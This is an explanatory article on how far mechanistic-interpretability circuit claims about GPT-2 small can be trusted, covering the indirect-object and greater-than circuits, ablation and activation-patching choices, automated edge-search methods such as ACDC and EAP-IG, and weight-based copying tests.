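# How far circuit claims about GPT-2 small can be trusted: reproducibility, and evidence from weights and from activations

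## What a circuit claim about GPT-2 small asserts

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network's internal parts produce its outputs. Researchers who study language models this way often look for circuits. A circuit is a subset of a model's parts and connections that, according to its discoverers, carries out one behaviour, such as choosing a verb that agrees with its subject. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov noted in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) that researchers had looked for circuits most often in GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. How far to trust a circuit depends on exactly what its discoverers claim, and understanding that claim requires some knowledge of the model.

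### The model and its graph

GPT-2 small takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, "John" is one token, while "1732" is split into "17" and "32". At each position in the text, the model produces a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

GPT-2 small represents each position in its input as a vector of 768 numbers, which starts as an encoding of the token and its place in the sequence. Twelve layers then follow, each with 12 attention heads and then an MLP block (a multi-layer perceptron, here a bank of 3,072 simple units). Every head and MLP block takes the current vector as input and adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and treats it as a communication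 channel. The stream does no processing itself. Whatever a head in layer 2 adds stays available to a head in layer 9 unless a component in between cancels it. Researchers say that components "read from" and "write to" the stream.

Only attention heads carry information from one position to another. An MLP block transforms what is already present at a single position.

Elhage and colleagues showed that a head's work splits into two separable operations. Leaving out a scaling factor and a normalisation step, they are

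$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(x_i^{T}\, W_{QK}\, x_j\right), \qquad h_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

where $x_i$ is the residual stream at position $i$, $A_{ij}$ is the attention that position $i$ pays to position $j$ (which can't come later in the text), and $h_i$ is what the head adds at position $i$. The QK matrix $W_{QK}$ is the product of the head's query and key weights, and it determines where the head attends. The OV matrix $W_{OV}$ is the product of its output and value weights. It determines what the head writes, given where it attends. Once training ends the two matrices never change, whereas the attention pattern $A$ is different for every prompt. A researcher can therefore study a head by multiplying out its weights or by running the model and recording what happens, and the two approaches don't always point to the same circuit.

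Researchers represent the model as a graph to search for circuits. The nodes are the 144 heads, the 12 MLP blocks, the input embedding and the output logits. Each node has an edge to every later node, because all later components can read what it writes to the stream. Heads receive three edges from each earlier node, one each for their query, key and value inputs. There are 31,320 edges into heads, 1,014 into MLP blocks and 157 into the logits. The total is 32,491, the figure Hanna and colleagues give.

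The number of edges depends on how the graph is defined, though. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) gives every token position its own copy of the graph, which produces roughly 590,000 edges for a typical indirect-object prompt. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) uses a coarser graph with 2,041 edges. A statement that a circuit contains 1% of the model's edges therefore means little unless it specifies the graph.

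### One sentence through the indirect-object circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues published the best-known of these circuits in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). The model's task is indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary". They generated these prompts from 15 templates, filling in names, places and objects at random.

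The main measure is the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the wrong one. It averages 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, a gap that makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one, and GPT-2 small ranks the correct name higher 99.3% of the time. The subtraction cancels anything that raises both logits equally, such as a general tendency to predict a name. The logit difference therefore doesn't measure how the model comes to predict a name rather than another kind of word, even though the correct name receives a probability of only 49% on average.

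A person could solve the task by listing the names in the sentence, crossing out the one that occurs twice and giving the one that remains. Wang and colleagues claim that 26 attention heads implement roughly this procedure. They found these heads by intervening on the model's activations, starting from the logits and working backwards. The table sorts the heads into the paper's seven classes. Head numbers give the layer and then the head, both counted from zero, so 9.6 is the seventh head of the tenth layer.

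| Class | Heads | Active at | Attends mainly to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "went" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | second "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" | "Mary" |
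| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | final "to" | varies by head |

First, the previous-token heads attend from "went" to the token just before it, "John", and add to the residual stream at "went" the information that "John" preceded it.

Two kinds of attention head detect the repetition at the second "John". The duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and record its position. The induction heads attend to the next token, "went", because the information that the previous-token heads stored there matches the current name. Elhage and colleagues had already described induction heads as continuing repeated text by raising the score of B after A B … A. That behavior alone would promote "went" in this sentence. In the IOI circuit, their output instead indicates where the earlier "John" was and that the name is a duplicate. Wang and colleagues did not investigate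 how that works.

The signal is still at the wrong position, since the prediction happens at the final "to". The S-inhibition heads (S for subject) bring it there. They attend from "to" to the second "John", with an average attention of 0.51, and what they write enters the queries of the name movers and lowers the attention those heads pay to "John". Wang and colleagues separated two ingredients in this message: the identity of the repeated name and the position of its first occurrence. They substituted S-inhibition outputs from altered sentences in which one ingredient or both pointed the wrong way, and found that the resulting logit difference came close to

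$$2.31\, S_{pos} + 0.99\, S_{tok}$$

where each $S$ is 1 when its ingredient is intact and −1 when it is inverted. Position counts for more than twice as much as the name itself.

With "John" suppressed, the name movers attend mostly to "Mary" (average attention 0.59) and copy what they attend to into the output, which raises the logit of "Mary". The negative name movers also attend to "Mary" but lower its logit. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedges against the heavy penalty for confident mistakes in training. The backup name movers normally contribute little but take over the copying when an experimenter disables the name movers.

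When Wang and colleagues ablated every head except the circuit's 26, those heads kept 87% of the logit difference, but all the MLP blocks were still running. Removing any single MLP block after the first has little effect, but removing all eleven together lowers the logit difference to −1.1, which means the model prefers "John". The claim is therefore about a circuit of attention heads that works with the MLP blocks intact, and the paper left open what those blocks supply to it.

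The other much-studied circuit relies mainly on MLP blocks. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, gave GPT-2 small sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and found that it reliably prefers two-digit endings above 32. Their measure, the total probability of valid end years minus that of invalid ones, averaged 81.7%. Seven heads in layers 5 to 9 attend from the end of the sentence to the "32" and write that year into the stream. MLP blocks 8 to 11 then turn it into a preference for later years. Block 8 acts mainly through the blocks above it, blocks 9 and 10 raise the years after 32, and block 11 favours approximately the first fifty of them, which in effect limits the length of the war. In block 10, the ten most important units together produce a rough version of the comparison, which no single unit performs alone. When only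 the circuit's own paths received the real start year and the rest of the model received one ending in "01", performance stayed at 89.5% of the original.

### Four claims in one word

Someone who says that GPT-2 small "has an IOI circuit" may mean that certain components matter for the task (location), that information passes between them along certain connections (wiring), that each component does a particular computation (role), or that no other subset of the model would perform the task as well (uniqueness). These claims need different evidence, and the evidence for the published circuits supports some of them much better than others.

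A claim about location is the most modest of the four. For IOI, the claim is that these 26 heads matter and the other 118 don't matter much. Researchers still have to decide where to draw the boundary. Wang and colleagues chose their eight backup heads by taking those that weren't already in another class and had an effect above 2%, a choice they call arbitrary. How small the circuit looks also depends on what is counted. Its 26 heads are 18% of the model's heads, but the paper reports 1.1% because it counts pairs of head and token position.

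Two circuits can contain the same heads but connect them differently. Wang and colleagues traced some connections individually, showing for instance that the S-inhibition heads act on the queries of the name movers, but their paper mostly describes the circuit as classes of heads and the relations among them. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) needed an explicit list of edges to test their search algorithm, ACDC, against. Their list for the IOI circuit had 1,041 edges. They warned that such hand-made circuits probably include superfluous edges and miss some that matter more. *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, by Hanna and colleagues, gives direct evidence that finding the right heads doesn't guarantee finding the right connections. It compares two fast methods for scoring edges. Both recovered most of the components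 in the reference circuits, but one produced circuits that preserved the model's behaviour better.

A component's role is information that a list of nodes and edges doesn't contain. Conmy and colleagues treat explaining the components as a separate step after finding the subgraph, and *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) reserves the term "mechanistic interpretability" for that step. The labels in the table above are all role claims, and some are better supported than others. The support for the name movers is good. Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at the position of a name, passed it through each head's OV matrix and on to the logits, and checked whether the same name was among the top five outputs. It was more than 95% of the time for the name movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They also list several checks on the weights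 of the duplicate-token and induction heads, but they had no time to carry them out.

A role claim also implies predictions that a location claim doesn't. If the circuit works by detecting the repeated name, then repeating the other name as well should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt. The model then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. Inserting a sentence about John instead had no such effect (0.4%). These results support the account, though Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have devised the prompts without knowing the circuit. The S-inhibition heads also responded to the prompts in a way the account doesn't cover.

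A role observed on one kind of prompt may also fail to describe what a component does in general. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 are the two clearest induction heads in the IOI circuit. They are also among the seven heads that pass on the start year in the greater-than circuit, where the example sentence contains no repeated name for them to detect. The name "greater-than" may not describe that circuit accurately either. Hanna and colleagues found that prompts of the form "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17" activate the same circuit, and that the model then predicts years after 1732, although only earlier years make sense. They could not rule out that the MLP blocks work like a lookup table, with the right years memorised for each start year.

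People who write "the IOI circuit", or who define a circuit as the minimal subgraph that reproduces a behaviour, usually assume without argument that there is only one. Wang and colleagues give the counterexample of a model with two identical sub-circuits running in parallel, either of which is enough to produce the answer. A researcher who finds one of them has a circuit that passes the test but leaves out half the mechanism. They also report that the exact choice of backup heads makes no significant difference to how their own circuit behaves, which implies that several slightly different versions would have done about equally well. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) makes the stronger, general claim that the idea of a single correct circuit is often ill-defined, and argues that researchers should report circuits with an estimate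 of uncertainty, as they would any other quantity inferred from a sample.

### Measuring how far two circuits agree

Researchers usually compare the circuits found by two searches using the Jaccard index, as Méloux and colleagues do. The index is the number of edges the two circuits share divided by the number of edges that appear in at least one of them.

$$J(E_1, E_2) = \frac{|E_1 \cap E_2|}{|E_1 \cup E_2|}$$

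The index runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical circuits, and values in between are lower than most people expect. If two circuits of 200 edges each share 100 edges, half of each circuit is in the other, but together they contain 300 different edges, so the index is 100/300, or 0.33. To reach 0.67, they would have to share 160 edges.

Two random sets of 200 edges out of 32,491 would share 200 × 200 / 32,491 edges on average, or slightly more than one, which gives an index of about 0.003. The index of 0.33 is about a hundred times higher than this chance level, but half of each circuit's edges are still missing from the other.

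The baseline depends on the size of the circuits and of the graph. Two random sets of 3,000 edges would have an index of about 0.05 in the same graph, as would two random sets of 200 edges in the 2,041-edge version. A single value is hard to interpret without the circuit size, so it helps to plot the index against the number of edges, as *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) does for GPT-2 small.

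A difference in size can also be mistaken for disagreement. For the greater-than task, ACDC returned a circuit of 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. Conmy and colleagues represent the hand-made circuit as 262 edges, so the Jaccard index of the two circuits is 68/262, or 0.26.

The same formula compares location when computed over heads instead of edges. It does not compare role, because two researchers can agree on every edge and still disagree about what the heads compute.

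### Why GPT-2 small, still

GPT-2 small is tiny and very old by the standards of 2026, and nobody studies it for its abilities. Researchers use it largely because it is small. Measuring the effect of every edge directly requires a separate run of the model for each edge and each prompt. This takes so much compute that Méloux and colleagues did the exact calculation only for GPT-2 small on IOI, although they also worked with a Llama model of about a billion parameters. They also included GPT-2 small because the original studies of ACDC and of the main gradient-based methods all used it, so new results can be compared with older ones. It also has hand-made circuits, and few other language models have reference circuits worked out in comparable detail. Recent papers tend to keep GPT-2 small and add newer models. *Circuit Condensation*, for example, runs the same experiments on models up to Qwen3-4B,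 whose graph has 22 times as many edges.

The choice of GPT-2 small restricts which tasks researchers can study. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna and colleagues left out several tasks from the literature because GPT-2 small can't do them. The remaining tasks mostly use tidy fill-in-the-blank templates. Every name in the IOI prompts is a single token, and the greater-than prompts use only years that GPT-2's tokeniser splits into two tokens. Templates suit the standard methods, which compare each prompt with an altered version. *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out that these altered versions are easy to write for IOI or greater-than, but much harder for natural text or behaviour that takes several steps. A method that does well on GPT-2 small has therefore been tested under favourable conditions.

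Some findings may also be specific to GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues suspect that the backup name movers exist because the model was trained with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and so would favor having backups. Many newer language models are trained without dropout. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, Wang and colleagues again found a small set of heads that directly affect the logits, but not all of those heads attended to the two names.

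GPT-2 small is the product of a single training run. The heads within a layer are interchangeable before training, so if a second network of the same design were trained from a different random start, head 9.9 would be no more likely than any other head in layer 9 to become a name mover. No experiment on the released weights can show whether the second network would have name movers at all.

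## What patching and ablation measure

Most of the evidence for the IOI and greater-than circuits comes from interventions, in which a researcher changes one or more activations while GPT-2 small processes a prompt and records how the output changes. Ablation aims to remove the information a component carries, while activation patching replaces the component's activation with its value from a different prompt. Papers use the two names loosely, partly because every ablation also has to replace the original activation with some value. The choice of that value substantially affects the result.

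### What to put in a head's place

Later components still read the residual stream when a head is removed, so a researcher has to replace the head's output with something. The simplest replacement is a vector of zeros. Wang and colleagues tried this zero ablation on IOI and got noisy results. They suspect that later components rely on a head's average output as a fixed offset, which zero ablation removes along with the information.

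Mean ablation replaces a head's output with its average over a set of prompts, which keeps any constant offset and removes only what varies across those prompts. Every IOI prompt repeats a name, so an average over IOI prompts would still contain the signal that some name is a duplicate. Wang and colleagues instead averaged over sentences with three different names, separately for each template so that a given position always had the same grammatical role.

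An average may still be a vector that the head never produces. Resample ablation avoids this by using the head's output on another prompt, chosen at random. Conmy and colleagues cite the argument that values from real prompts are better because zeros and averages both push the model too far from states it could reach. But resampling can also insert false information. If the value comes from a sentence about Alice, it replaces the information about Mary with information about Alice.

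Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the loss of information deletion and the insertion of misleading information spoofing. They argue that only deletion should count towards a component's importance. Their optimal ablation replaces the component's output with the one constant vector that does the least damage over all the task's prompts:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[ L\big(M_A(x, a),\, M(x)\big)\right]$$

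Here $M(x)$ is the model's normal output on prompt $x$, $M_A(x,a)$ is its output when component $A$ always writes $a$, and $L$ measures how far apart the two outputs are. No formula gives $a^*$, so Li and Janson start from $A$'s mean output and improve it by gradient descent. A constant can't depend on the prompt, so replacing $A$'s output with one deletes all the information $A$ carried about the prompt. Choosing the best constant minimizes spoofing.

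They then compared the methods on the heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small, using IOI prompts. One method, counterfactual ablation, replaces a component's value with its value on a copy of the same sentence with random names.

| Ablation | Replacement value | Damage under optimal ablation, as a share of the damage under this method (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
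|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | zeros | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | average over prompts | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | value from a random prompt | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | least damaging constant | 100% | 0.907 |
| Counterfactual | value from the same sentence with other names | 88.9% | 1 |

If Li and Janson are right, about two-thirds of the damage that mean ablation does to a typical component is spoofing, and zero ablation overstates a typical component's importance about ninefold. Optimal ablation has a blind spot, though. A constant stands in perfectly for whatever a component contributes equally on every prompt, so a component can be indispensable to the model and still score zero. That is acceptable if the question is which component carries the information that distinguishes one prompt from another. It's less acceptable if the question is what the model needs in order to work at all.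 (The choice of ablation also moves the faithfulness scores of whole circuits.)

### Noising and denoising

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) distinguish two directions of patching in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Both use a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, which differs in a way that matters for the task. Noising runs the model on the clean prompt and replaces an activation with its value from the corrupted prompt. If the behaviour breaks, the activation was necessary. Denoising runs the model on the corrupted prompt and restores an activation to its clean value. If the behaviour returns, the activation was sufficient.

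The two directions can give different results, so they aren't interchangeable. As an invented example, suppose the logit difference is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and that it depends only on two heads, A and B. The table gives the logit difference after each intervention.

| How the heads combine | Noise A | Noise A and B | Denoise A | Denoise A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
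| Either head is enough | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Both heads are needed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Each head adds half | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |

If either of two heads, A and B, is enough to produce a behaviour, noising A has no effect because B still has its clean value, whereas denoising A fully restores the behaviour. A researcher who only noised heads one at a time would conclude that neither matters. If both heads are needed, noising A destroys the behaviour and denoising A does not restore it, so a researcher who only denoised heads one at a time would miss both. Noising and denoising agree only when the heads' contributions are additive.

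Heimersheim and Nanda expect real models to contain both arrangements. Backup heads that work in parallel resemble the first row of the table, and a head that depends on an earlier head resembles the second.

Denoising also favours components late in the model. In another of Heimersheim and Nanda's toy circuits, which completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace" and a single MLP unit then activates on the combination. Noising shows that the head, the unit and both input words are necessary. Denoising one component at a time identifies only the unit, because its clean value already includes the effects of the earlier components. A successful denoising experiment may therefore identify only one slice through the circuit.

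### Which difference the prompts trace

Patching only detects components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. If the clean prompt is "Mary and John … John", swapping the names throughout ("John and Mary … Mary") changes the answer from "Mary" to "John" but keeps it as the first name in the sentence. Patching then detects heads that carry the name but not heads that carry only its position. Changing just the last name to "Mary" alters both the answer and its position. Replacing the names with three unrelated ones removes everything the task depends on.

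Researchers have used several of these on the same task. Wang and colleagues used three random names, while Hanna and colleagues replaced only the second "John" with a third name, such as "Sally". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, measured how much such choices matter, using denoising throughout.

They first replaced the second "John" with "Mary" and restored each head's clean output in turn, counting a head as detected if its effect on the logit difference was at least two standard deviations from the average. This detected three of the four S-inhibition heads but only one of the three name movers. They then left the second "John" alone and replaced the first two names with random ones, which detected all three name movers and none of the S-inhibition heads. Both lists are correct, because the two replacements test different things.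 A plausible reason the second test missed the S-inhibition heads is that they steer the name movers' attention, and steering it to where "Mary" used to be doesn't help when a random name is there instead.

Zhang and Nanda compared two corruption methods, and their results are harder to explain away. Token replacement swaps a word for a similar one, as in all the examples so far. Gaussian-noise corruption keeps the word but adds random numbers to its embedding, with a spread three times that of token embeddings. On the greater-than task, Zhang and Nanda either replaced the last two digits of the start year with "01" or added noise to their embeddings, then denoised the heads one by one over 300 prompts.

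| Measure | Positive effect under token replacement | Positive effect under Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 6.9, 7.10, 8.11, 9.1, 10.4 | 0.9, 7.10, 8.10, 9.1, 10.4 |
| Probability | 7.10, 8.11, 9.1 | 5.5, 6.1, 6.9, 7.10, 7.11, 8.8, 9.1 |
| KL divergence | 6.9, 7.10, 8.11, 9.1 | 5.5, 6.1, 6.9, 7.10, 7.11, 8.8, 9.1 |

(KL divergence compares the model's whole output distribution before and after an intervention, not just the scores of particular answers.)

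Zhang and Nanda describe the two sets of heads as mostly disjoint and the noise results as inconsistent with the published circuit. Their own lists show slightly better results for noise than that description suggests. Under the logit difference, noise also gave three heads a negative effect, and noise and token replacement share three of the ten heads that either method flagged, a Jaccard index of 0.3. Under probability, noise identified 5.5, 6.9, 7.10 and 9.1, all in the published greater-than circuit, and token replacement never found 5.5.

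The main problem with corrupting inputs with noise is that the results are unstable. Head 6.1 helps the model when the effect is measured by probability but hurts it when measured by logit difference. Only heads 7.10 and 9.1 appear under every combination of measure and corruption, so they are the most trustworthy.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise behaves this way because it puts the model into states that didn't occur in training, and their IOI experiments offer some support, which they call tentative. On clean prompts, the name movers gave "Mary" an average attention of 0.58. Token replacement preserved that pattern with the names' roles switched, while noise split the attention almost evenly, with 0.26 to "Mary" and 0.21 to "John". Restoring the S-inhibition heads' values brought back the full logit difference under token replacement, but only about half of it under noise. Noise also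 made head 0.10, a duplicate-token head that normally helps, look harmful, and seems to have damaged parts of the model that the experimenters weren't testing.

The output measure can also hide heads. With the second "John" replaced by "Mary", the original answer has a probability of only 0.03 before any patching. A negative name mover can lower that by at most 0.03, so Zhang and Nanda missed one, head 11.10, when they measured probability. They found it with the logit difference, which has no lower bound.

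### Following one path

Ordinary patching lets a change spread through every later component. If patching a head changes the logits, the head may have written to them directly or may have acted through ten other heads. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced for the IOI study, restricts the change to a chosen route. To test whether S-inhibition head 8.6 acts on the query of name mover 9.9, for example, an experimenter would do the following:

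1. Run the model on an IOI prompt and on the same prompt with three random names, saving all activations.
2. Run the IOI prompt again with every head frozen at its saved value, except 8.6, which gets its value from the random-name prompt.
3. Record the query that 9.9 would compute in this run.
4. Run the IOI prompt once more with that query as the only change, and measure the logit difference.

Freezing the other heads blocks indirect routes through them. Wang and colleagues averaged each measurement over more than 200 pairs of prompts. They first looked for heads that affect the logits directly and found the name movers. They then looked for heads that affect the name movers' queries, found the S-inhibition heads, and continued in the same way.

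Path patching can distinguish some arrangements that ordinary patching cannot. Heimersheim and Nanda describe two arrangements of components A and B. In the first, A affects the output only through B. In the second, A affects the output directly, while B reads A's signal and boosts or dampens it. Patching A and B as wholes gives the same results for both arrangements, but patching the direct path from A to the output has an effect only in the second.

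Wang and colleagues froze the heads but let the MLP blocks recompute, so the paths they call "direct" include routes through MLP blocks. In the graph with 32,491 edges, MLP blocks are nodes, just as heads are. A single connection between two heads in the IOI paper may therefore correspond to two or more edges in a circuit found by automated search, and such a mismatch is not evidence against either circuit. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field, credits Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues with extending path patching to any number of paths at once.

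### When other heads take over

Path patching also shows why ablation can understate what a head does. Suppose a head adds 3 to the logit difference, and a backup head adds an extra 2 when the first head is removed. Path patching from the head to the logits holds the backup fixed and measures a direct effect of 3. Ablation lets the backup compensate, which researchers call self-repair, so the logit difference falls by only 3 − 2 = 1. Both numbers are correct, but only path patching isolates the head's direct contribution from the backup's response.

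When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, or roughly 0.18 out of 3.56, though they had expected the ablation to severely impair the circuit. They repeated path patching on the ablated model and found the eight backup name movers, which had taken over the copying.

New copying explains only part of the recovery. The negative name movers also suppressed the right answer less than before, and 10.7 began to support it. The eight backups also differ from one another. Four attend and copy much as name movers do. Two (10.2 and 11.9) attend equally to both names and copy both, while 11.2 favours "John" and 9.7 attends to the second "John" and writes against it. The label "backup name mover" therefore describes what happened to the logit difference better than what each head computes. Wang and colleagues could not say how the heads compensate.

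Self-repair is usually incomplete, which limits how much it harms circuit discovery. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an earlier study in which backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, ablating a head with a direct effect of 3 would still show a loss of 0.9, which is enough to notice. The remaining loss can be much smaller, as it was for the name movers, at least when an experimenter removes a whole class of heads together.

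### Searching through every edge

Wang and colleagues used path patching by hand to study one task in one model. The automated methods apply the same kind of intervention to every edge in the graph.

ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), an algorithm by Conmy and colleagues, starts with the whole graph and prunes edges, working from the output back towards the input. At each edge, it substitutes the corrupted value and measures how much the output changes. If the change is smaller than a threshold set by the researcher, ACDC permanently deletes the edge and tests the next one with that deletion in place. When two edges do the same job, ACDC keeps only one, and the order of testing determines which. It deletes the first one it tests, because the second still does the job, and then keeps the second, because deleting both would change the output.

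ACDC also needs a fresh run of the model for each test. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, proposed edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the effect of corrupting every edge from two forward passes and one backward pass. The estimate for an edge from component $u$ to component $v$ is

$$\Delta L \approx (z'_u - z_u)^{T}\, \nabla_v L(s)$$

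where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the clean and corrupted prompts, and $\nabla_v L(s)$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of $v$, computed on the clean prompt $s$. The loss is the task measure with its sign reversed, so a positive $\Delta L$ means that corruption hurts. The formula multiplies how far the activation would move by how steeply the loss is changing at the starting point. It would be exact if the loss were a straight line. After scoring all the edges, a researcher keeps those with the largest scores, ignoring the sign so as not to lose edges that work against the task.

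Syed and colleagues checked EAP's estimates in a small four-layer model that completes Python documentation, because they lacked the compute to measure every edge exactly in GPT-2 small. The estimates agreed only weakly with the exact measurements ($R^2 = 0.27$), and they concluded that EAP overestimated effects roughly twofold. Even so, EAP recovered the hand-made circuits better than ACDC did on average over three tasks. They recommended running EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining edges.

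EAP fails where the loss is flat on the clean prompt. An edge can have a large effect and still score zero if the loss starts to change only once the edge's activation has moved partway towards its corrupted value. KL divergence is the worst case, because an unaltered model has zero divergence from itself, the lowest possible value, so the gradient is zero for every edge.

Hanna and colleagues dealt with this by averaging gradients along the way from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. Their method, EAP-IG (the letters stand for integrated gradients), blends the input embeddings of the two prompts in $m$ steps:

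$$\Delta L \approx (z'_u - z_u)^{T}\, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\left(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\right)$$

Here $z$ and $z'$ without subscripts are the embeddings of the whole clean and corrupted prompts. Hanna and colleagues use five steps, so the method takes up to five times as long as EAP but is still far faster than testing each edge.

This example shows how the averaging affects results when activations are redundant. Let $a$ and $b$ be two activations that rise together from 0 on the corrupted prompt to 1 on the clean prompt as we blend between the two. If either activation is enough, let performance be $\min(1, a+b)$. If both are needed, let it be $\max(0, a+b-1)$. The table shows the drop in performance from corrupting $a$ under each method.

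| Method | Either is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Noise $a$ alone | 0 | 1 |
| EAP | 0 | 1 |
| EAP-IG, five steps | 0.4 | 0.6 |

When two activations are redundant, performance on the clean prompt is already at its ceiling, so the gradient there is zero and EAP discards both. EAP-IG averages the gradient over blends of the corrupted and clean inputs that are 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% clean. The gradient is 1 at the first two blends and 0 at the other three, so both activations score 2/5 and EAP-IG keeps them.

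In this example, EAP-IG's estimate is further than EAP's from the effect of actually corrupting $a$, and that makes it more useful. Something similar may happen in GPT-2 small. Hanna and colleagues compared both methods with exact patching on six tasks. EAP-IG's scores correlated better with the exact ones (above 0.8 on every task), but its errors were not consistently smaller, and EAP came closer to the exact ranking of all the edges. EAP-IG came closer only among the top 50 or so, yet its circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's on the tasks they tried. Evidently, a method can approximate single-edge patching better without finding a better circuit.

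### Which disagreements matter

A correct account of the model would predict many of the disagreements between ablation and patching, and a further experiment can usually confirm the explanation. If noising a head has no effect but denoising it restores the behaviour, a second head probably does the same job, and noising both should break the behaviour. If a head has a direct effect of 3 but ablating it reduces the output by only 1, later heads should make up the other 2. Ablation can also have a larger effect than a head's direct path to the logits would suggest, as it should for S-inhibition heads, which act through the name movers. If zero ablation hurts performance far more than mean ablation, the component probably supplies a constant that later parts of the model rely on.

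Other disagreements point to a mistake. EAP and exact patching estimate the same quantity when the edge, the prompts and the measure are the same, so any gap between them is approximation error. An effect that appears with zeros or Gaussian noise, but disappears with matched prompts or an optimal constant, is more likely to be damage from the intervention than evidence about the component. A change of sign can reflect either how the model works or damage from the intervention. Head 10.7 changed sign because Wang and colleagues had removed the heads it normally works against, so the change reflects how the model works. Head 0.10 changed sign when Zhang and Nanda added noise to a token instead of replacing it, and their attention plots suggest that the noise had disrupted the head.

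Heimersheim and Nanda point out that denoising can make a patch look like a partial recovery when it has only disrupted the model. On a corrupted prompt, the model often assigns a high probability to the wrong name. Disrupting the model lowers that probability, which raises the logit difference. Checking the two names separately helps, since a head that restores the answer should make "Mary" more likely, not just "John" less likely.

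If a circuit fails when all its heads are tested together, neither backup heads nor interdependence between heads can explain the failure. If an experimenter corrupts all the circuit's heads at once, including the backups, and the model still prefers "Mary", some other part of the model can do the task and the circuit is incomplete. If restoring all of them on a corrupted prompt does not restore the behaviour, the circuit is missing a part needed for the task.

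## What can be read from the weights

Patching and ablation require a researcher to choose prompts, replacement values and an output measure. Working from GPT-2 small's weights alone avoids these choices, but the researcher still has to choose which vectors to feed into a head, because its matrices determine its response to any vector, including ones the model never produces.

### Testing whether a head copies

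The simplest weight-based test asks whether a head promotes the token it attends to. For head 9.9 and the name "Mary", the copying test that Wang and colleagues designed works as follows:

1. Take the residual stream at the position of "Mary", just after the first MLP block.
2. Multiply it by the head's OV matrix. The result is what 9.9 would write if it gave "Mary" all of its attention.
3. Apply the model's final normalisation and its unembedding matrix, which converts a vector into a logit for every token.
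4. Check whether "Mary" is among the five highest logits.

A head's copy score is the share of names that pass, which was above 95% for the name movers. For the negative name movers, Wang and colleagues reversed the sign of the OV matrix, so a high score means the head lowers the logit of whatever it attends to. Those heads scored 98%, compared with 12% for an average head.

The copying test supports the claim that a head will promote (or suppress) a name if it attends to that name, but it can't show that the head ever attends to names. The test depends on activations as well as weights, because the vector in step 1 comes from running the first layer on real sentences. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, ran a stricter version that counts only the highest logit. Head 9.9 scored 100% and the S-inhibition heads scored 0%, as expected from their published roles.

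### From names to the whole vocabulary

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) applied the test to head 10.7, one of the two negative name movers, and extended it from names to GPT-2's entire vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. It represented each token by its "effective embedding", the output of the first MLP block for that token alone. The original embedding matters little after that block, since deleting it from the residual stream there slightly improved the model's average loss, from 3.047 to 3.044. An effective embedding depends only on the token, so the test requires no prompts.

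Multiplying the effective embeddings by head 10.7's OV matrix and then by the unembedding matrix gives a table with one column per token. Each column lists how much attending to that token would change every logit. If head 10.7 suppresses what it attends to, the entry for the token itself should be among the lowest in its column. It was among the ten lowest for 84.70% of tokens. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the".

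The QK matrix shows what the head attends to. McDougall and colleagues used a token's unembedding vector as the query, to represent a residual stream that already predicts that token, and effective embeddings as the keys. For 95.72% of tokens, the predicted token itself received the highest attention score. The match was much weaker when they used effective embeddings as queries too. This is evidence against the head just matching similar vectors, which was possible because GPT-2 small uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding.

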